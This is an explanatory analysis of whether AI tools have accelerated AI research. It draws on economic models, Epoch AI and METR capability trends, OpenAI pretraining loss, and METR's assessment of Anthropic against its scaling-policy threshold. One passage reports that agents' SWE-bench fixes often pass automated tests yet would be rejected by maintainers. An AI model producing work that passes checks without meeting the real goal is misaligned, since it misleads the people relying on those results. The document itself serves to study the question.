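| Gain in researchers' speed | Research progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 2.5× (Kwa's estimate) | 1.66× | 1.44× |
| 4× (Anthropic's poll) | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| 5.3× | 2.50× | 2.00× |

Both the 45-fold increase in code and the fourfold gain in the poll could therefore be accurate even if overall AI progress had not doubled. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined the speed-up using the company's internal data.

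The exponents are guesses, and the estimate depends heavily on them. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with which a fourfold gain in speed raises overall progress by a factor of 1.3 and 2.1 respectively. Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Greenblatt thought this far too high, because in his model the labour exponent would have to be as low as about 0.25 for Anthropic to be right.

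Growth in computing power could easily hide such a gain or be mistaken for one. Kwa says research compute is tripling every year, which by itself speeds up progress by a factor of $3^{0.45}$, or 1.6, in this model. A fourfold gain in researchers' speed speeds up progress about as much as 18 months of growth in compute. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research progress would be five times as fast, but researchers' speed would account for only a factor of two.

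Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a company increases the agents' share of its research compute 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%, it has about a tenth less for experiments. In Greenblatt's model this reduces progress by about 5%, so the agents have to make up for that loss before they produce a net speedup.

The model describes the pace of progress at a single moment and does not account for further progress becoming harder. A fourfold gain that never grew would be only a one-time increase (a level effect). AI would have to keep making researchers faster to raise the growth rate itself (a growth effect).

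### Can researchers do without more chips?

Greenblatt's equation assumes that better research can always make up for a shortage of computing power, at least partly. For example, researchers might plan experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But if every serious idea needs a test at nearly full scale, extra thinking will only add more untested ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all, and estimated the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ (sigma) from

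$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their pay and $r$ is the price of compute. When computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, the company uses $\sigma$% more of it per employee. A value above one means that the two can replace each other fairly easily.

The economists first measured $K$ in raw computing power and found an elasticity of 2.58. They then measured it in experiments the size of the company's largest models, which become more expensive as those models grow, and found −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

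The two methods disagree because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of computing halves, and the largest models need ten times as much compute to train. A company responds by buying ten times as much research compute per employee. Measured in raw computing power, that is an elasticity of 3.3. But a full-size experiment now costs five times as much, and the company still runs as many per employee as before. It has not replaced any experiments with more staff, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

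Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute, and a different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of one.

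How much the elasticity matters depends on how fast AI makes researchers. The following table uses Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute and holds the amount of compute fixed:

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Research progress with labour 4× as fast | With labour 40× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's model) | 2.1× | 7.6× |
| 2.58 | 2.5× | 17× |

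The three positive elasticities give fairly similar results for a fourfold gain, but for a 40-fold gain the results range from about 2 to 17. Observations from 2026 therefore may not show whether computing power will limit later progress.

The elasticity also affects whether software progress could become self-sustaining without more chips once AI can replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above one, self-sustaining progress requires $\lambda$ to be larger than $\beta$ in the research equation, the condition that Eth and Davidson considered. If it is below one, $\beta$ must be negative, which would mean that progress speeds up even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

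AI could ease the bottleneck by getting better at predicting from small experiments what will work in a large model. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable enough, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. A fixed advantage would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, so the predictions would have to keep improving. Anthropic's agents had not solved this problem, since their supervision method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

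## Has the pace of AI capability gains changed since 2024?

Estimates of how much faster AI should improve when researchers speed up depend heavily on assumed exponents. Measuring whether models have been improving faster is more direct, and by most measures they have, starting in 2024. The cause is unclear because AI companies adopted a powerful new training method that year while also buying far more chips.

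### How test scores become a straight line

No single test can track AI models for long. Models from 2022 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for those of 2026, and every leading model now gets nearly full marks on tests that suited the 2022 models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines scores from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, using at least four for each model.

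The method resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability $\theta$, and each question has a difficulty $b$ and a number $a$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In the version Epoch AI uses for individual questions, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Two models can be scored on the same scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests.

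On this scale, a straight line means that the odds of solving any given question grow by the same factor each year. If $a$ is 1 and ability rises by one unit a year, a model's chance on a hard question might go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The units are a convention that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The spacing between scores is also partly a modelling choice. Stretching the lower part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but could remove a bend in the trend, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which may not be twice the gain in anything useful.

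METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the model's success rate at 50%. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model completes about half of the test tasks that take people about that long. It doesn't mean that the model works for that long, or that it could replace a person for half a day.

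Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, the horizons of more recent models have doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI looked for a single break in the same measure and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The estimated speed-up evidently depends a good deal on which models and dates each trend line includes.

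### When models outrun the tasks

Time horizons have also become harder to measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, but also growing difficulty in measuring that progress.

A simple example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the longest tasks in the collection take people 16 hours, and a new model solves 80% of them. Its 50% horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but no task is long enough to show where it lies. The answer has to come from the assumed shape of the curve:

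$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ is how steeply success falls with length. The horizon is 64 hours if $k = 1$ and 256 hours if $k = 0.5$. The two estimates differ by two doublings, or seven months of progress at the recent rate, though the model's results on the longest tasks are identical. Testing on longer tasks would solve the problem, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

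### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI first reported an acceleration in its own index, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warned that scores from before 2023, which partly determine the earlier rate, are very uncertain.

In April 2026 it published a stricter test, which fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from a coding test called WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. Between them were a line with one possible bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen gradually.

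A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even when it is useless for prediction. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves on models they had not yet seen:

1. It fitted each curve to the models released before an early cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. It compared each curve's predictions for the next six months with what the new models actually scored.
3. It added one more model to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison.
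4. It ranked the curves by their average error, then left out some of the data to see whether the winner changed.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted the data best overall, with reasoning models showing a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast. In a related analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gained 6. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration and was best fitted by a single straight line.

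The result held up when Epoch AI changed which releases it counted, an important check because companies that release models more often can appear to progress faster. Fitting separate lines did benefit from hindsight, since by April 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had been a turning point. On individual measures, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the separate lines, so the study does not settle whether the slope changed once or is still increasing. One new method could cause a single change, but a strengthening self-improvement loop should keep steepening the curve.

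### A real bend with an ordinary cause

AI coding tools are unlikely to have doubled the pace of AI progress in 2024. At the time, they mostly completed lines of code, and experienced developers in METR's first trial were still slower with AI in early 2025.

Reasoning models are a better explanation, though the label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used much more reinforcement learning after the main phase of training, rewarding models for correct answers. The models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's data can't separate the effects of these changes.

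A training method like reinforcement learning can speed up progress for a limited time because it starts with so little computing power. Suppose it uses 1% as much at first as the main phase of training. A company can increase that 100-fold before the two are equal, without needing many more chips. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total supply, and the extra progress ends.

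By September 2026 the faster pace of progress had continued but had not visibly increased. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024. Two years later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is a gain of nearly 15 points a year, the same rate Epoch AI had found after April 2024. Progress also looks steady since November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. If the pace had doubled at that point, the best score would have been about 179 by September 2026. This is a rough check, because each score has a margin of error of several points, Epoch AI can revise old scores when it adds tests, and unreleased models are missing.

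A steady total can also hide changes at individual companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 bend was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't bend until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people credit coding agents with this second bend, though nobody credited them with the first. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got its gains from reasoning later than OpenAI did. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's internal index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, which raises the same question.

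### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

One measure, how well a model predicts text after pretraining, leaves out reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, before it learns to reason or follow instructions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models do this, going back to GPT-3.5.

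The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

According to OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. A lower loss is better, and these losses mean that the models typically assigned the correct token probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

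METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

Reasoning models can't directly explain this bend, because the loss describes a model before that stage of training. The 2024 bend, for its part, is invisible in the loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

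| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 scored clearly lower than o3 on the tests, even though it was clearly better at predicting text.

The factor of seven also depends on an unusually slow starting period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which accounts for nearly all of the fall before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, and the recent pace is less than three times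 that.

### Why the loss should have slowed down

Even a constant pace would have been surprising. Scaling laws are formulas that describe how the loss falls as a company uses more computing power. A common form is

$$L = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in $C$ removes the same *share* of the loss above the floor, so the improvements get smaller. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and each tenfold increase removes 12% of the rest. A model with a loss of 0.9 then improves by 0.048, its successor by 0.042, and the next by 0.037. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls more and more slowly.

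Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right floor for its test data. The table shows how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce METR's two slopes, starting from a loss of 0.9, under different assumptions:

| Floor | Share removed by each tenfold increase | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.8× | 7,400× |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.8× | 160× |
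| 0.2 | 20% | 1.4× | 14× |

By common estimates, better algorithms alone increase effective compute about threefold a year. In every row, effective compute grew more slowly than that before 2026, even though companies were also buying more chips. After that it grew at least 14-fold a year, and implausibly fast in two rows. This pattern looks more like a stall followed by a catch-up than like steady research that suddenly became more productive.

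gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for a catch-up from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its backlog of ideas and trained larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

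Raschka asked for a plot of loss against training compute, which would help to test this. If the 2026 models lie on the old scaling curve, bigger training runs explain the fall. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods or data, though the plot would not show whether people or AI found them.

Anthropic has published some evidence that large training runs aren't essential. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Anthropic's loss curve also shows a large drop for an unreleased model from November. OpenAI's backlog can't explain a drop at Anthropic, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

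Some of the fall at OpenAI could come from how it was measured. The test text is from OpenAI's own codebase, and recent models train on more code, so they might have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this objection on 19 models that anyone can download. Their losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

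Changes in how models divide text into tokens could also affect the measured loss. If a passage has 100 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, the total is 90. A model that divides the same passage into 95 longer tokens and predicts it equally well has a loss of about 0.95 per token, so it appears worse. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for this change, the years without improvement may look flatter than they were, and the later bend sharper. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

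AI help remains a possible cause, because OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents heavily by early 2026. But Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think AI had already produced one.

Much of what makes models more capable also doesn't show up in the loss. Among the models Ivanov studied, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0) even when the loss stayed the same. That is about half the pace of the best downloadable models. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is therefore weak evidence of how much overall progress sped up.

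### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind's capability index kept rising at a steady rate while AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress and that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

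According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an outside measure of model capability, which brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Falling far behind therefore does not explain why Google reported a steady pace.

DeepMind's result weakens the argument that progress must speed up wherever AI writes most of the code. AI may still have helped, but rising difficulty could have offset its contribution, as with Moore's law.

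A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. The interview also appeared in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (موريس, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI can account for a large part of each year's progress while the total grows no faster, especially if it does work that people used to do. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a published trend, and this one included no figure to check.

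### Progress that computing power doesn't explain

To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers, researchers estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of how a company might do this. In 2025 it trains its best model with $10^{25}$ operations, and in 2026 it trains a better one with three times as many. From the scaling curve for its old methods, it works out that they would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model. The gain is

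$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and others estimated about threefold in their work on open models.

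MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a very different estimate of 16- to 60-fold per year. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This method captures later reductions in the compute needed for an existing capability, but it depends on which models companies choose to build. Suppose the first model to reach some level uses $10^{25}$ operations, although the methods of the time could have done it with a tenth as many. If another company builds the smaller model a year later, the method records a tenfold gain even though no algorithm has improved. Small models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, whose training compute isn't counted.

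Estimates that use only the best models avoid some of this, but methods that help mainly at large scale can bias them in a different way. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the efficiency gains grew with the amount of computing power. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In his invented figures, it saves about 10% in a small training run and makes a very large one four times as efficient. A company that discovers the design while its models are small, and then buys more chips, will see the gain grow without further research.

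To remove the bias, the company could test its new methods with the old amount of compute. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods at $10^{25}$ operations perform as well as the 2025 methods would with 2.5 times as many, so the gain falls from 3.3 to 2.5. Davidson thinks the error is usually small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. The error could be larger after a jump in the size of training runs. If OpenAI scaled up sharply in 2026 after a long pause, methods it had discovered years earlier would have become more valuable, and an outside estimate would count this as faster algorithmic progress.

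"Algorithmic" progress also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. The usual estimates are higher, at about threefold a year, which would be expected if many methods help only in large models. AI companies also have private methods and data that the experiment could not include. Companies can buy data, so efficiency gains from data may reflect larger budgets rather than more productive research.

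### Training for the tests

AI companies know which benchmarks the public follows, and they can train models on similar problems. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study concentrate on programming and mathematics. The companies have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to grade.

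WeirdML, the exception, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. Its steady trend could mean that part of the acceleration elsewhere came from training for particular kinds of test. There could also be too little data to show an acceleration, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

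Tuning can raise scores without changing how fast they rise. If real ability rises by 8 points a year and tuning adds 5 points to every model's score, scores still rise by 8 points a year. But if companies tune harder each year, adding 5 points to one year's model, 10 to the next and 15 to the one after, scores rise by 13 points a year even though ability still rises by 8.

Benchmark scores can greatly overstate how useful AI agents are. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software, and counts a fix as correct if it passes automatic tests. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes from recent agents. To find out whether this overstatement has grown and made the trend in scores steeper, researchers would need to show the same maintainers passing fixes from older agents and see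 whether they rejected a smaller share.

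## How much of Anthropic's speed-up is due to AI

Outsiders can tell from test scores and pretraining losses that models have begun to improve faster, but not whether AI tools, more chips or new training methods were responsible. They could answer much of this question with records that AI companies keep. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

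### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The evidence also included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI had sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

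Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

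Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

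### Twice the earlier rate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
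| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on LessWrong. The earlier trend must then have been about 15 points a year, so in its latest year Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

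The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes that METR's main method is right. The second row drops that assumption, and its lower end shows almost no acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gave for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the comparison with their models misleading.

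Mowshowitz points out that the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that they rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, which would be a plausible reading of the public models alone. There could still have been both a jump and faster growth afterward. dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also fit the data well. Part of what looks like faster growth may therefore be a one-time gain.

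METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", the kind that benchmarks can score. It also warned that Anthropic's models are reaching the top of more and more of its tests. Its judgement of "about twice" is the view of most of the staff who worked on the assessment, and is based on the redacted evidence as well as AECI.

### Training compute and the late-2025 rise

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 81-fold growth. If algorithmic efficiency had still only tripled, training compute would have had to grow 27-fold in a year. METR saw figures for training compute at each stage of training, and a change of that size would be hard to miss.

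As dprkay suggests, METR may mean only that training compute did not start doubling faster, which would still allow a jump from a single, unusually large model. METR's statement also doesn't rule out growth in experiment compute.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when they mattered more than they do now. The dates make this plausible. Anthropic's engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as before in the last quarter of 2025, compared with eight times by mid-2026. Models released in autumn 2025 came from research done months earlier, when AI was helping even less.

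Another possible cause of Anthropic's speed-up is reinforcement learning, because the company may have got its gains from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out that if coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, which one of them called the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

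The pace of progress can stay the same while its causes change. Suppose that in late 2025 a new training method added 0.8 to an old pace of 1 and AI added 0.2, for a total of 2. A year later, the method is nearly exhausted and adds 0.2, but AI has improved and adds 0.8. Progress is still twice as fast as the old pace, but AI's share of the increase has risen from 20% to 80%.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The 80% applies only to the increase in speed, so if progress is twice as fast as before, it would still be 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers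 reported only "signs of life". Most of the 80% must therefore come from people working faster with AI.

### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

The size of AI's contribution matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

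In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

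METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Different methods produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, a range far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so no measurement of this kind could show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

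In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing, Anthropic (November 2026) said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The first condition allows this, so the declaration is weak evidence of how much AI had sped up research by that date.

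### The contribution of experiment compute

The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that research at Anthropic has accelerated but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. When researchers can turn ideas into working code faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company benefits from giving them more computing power. Tadepalli (2026) calculates how much in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute.

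Suppose that AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive. In Greenblatt's model an extra 1% of compute always adds 0.45% to progress, so each chip becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should keep buying until experiment compute has also grown by a factor of $K$. The pace of research then rises by

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

If $K$ is 4, better labour contributes a factor of 2.14 and extra compute a factor of 1.87. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain. Tadepalli applies this share to the 80% that METR credits to AI:

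$$0.55 \times 80\% = 44\%$$

Experiment compute receives the other 36%, and the remaining 20% has neither cause.

Comments from Anthropic's staff give the argument some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and another who is "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute. Researchers are evidently running more experiments, but the experiments may be smaller, so the comments don't show how much more computing power the researchers use.

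The assumption of a constant price is doubtful. A company gets more experiment compute by buying chips, which are scarce, or by taking them away from training and from paying customers, which costs more the further it goes. Suppose that the price of the next unit rises in proportion to $E^{\eta}$, where $E$ is the amount of experiment compute. The company then buys less of it, and AI's share of the combined gain becomes

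$$\frac{0.55+\eta}{1+\eta}$$

| Rise in price with each doubling of experiment compute | Growth in experiment compute if AI makes researchers 4× as productive | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5× | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 2× | 1.6× | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |
| 4× | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |
| Company adds no compute | 1.0× | 100% | 80% |

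Barlark reports that Tadepalli also found that AI's share would reach 80% if the price rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The table shows that this 80% is a share of the combined gain. AI accounts for METR's 80% of the whole acceleration only if experiment compute did not respond at all.

Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its chips. But for AI to account for 80% of the combined gain, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because the company must think constantly about how to use its chips.

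In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But steady fourfold annual growth can't explain why progress became faster than before. Tadepalli's argument requires experiment compute to rise *above* its old trend, by as much as AI raised researchers' productivity. If total compute stayed on its trend while researchers became four times as productive, a company that was already using a quarter of its compute for experiments would have to devote all of it to them, leaving none for training models or serving customers.

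So a fully proportional response looks unlikely if AI's help was that large, and 44% is probably too low in Tadepalli's own model. The size of the underestimate depends on how Anthropic's division of computing power changed over the year.

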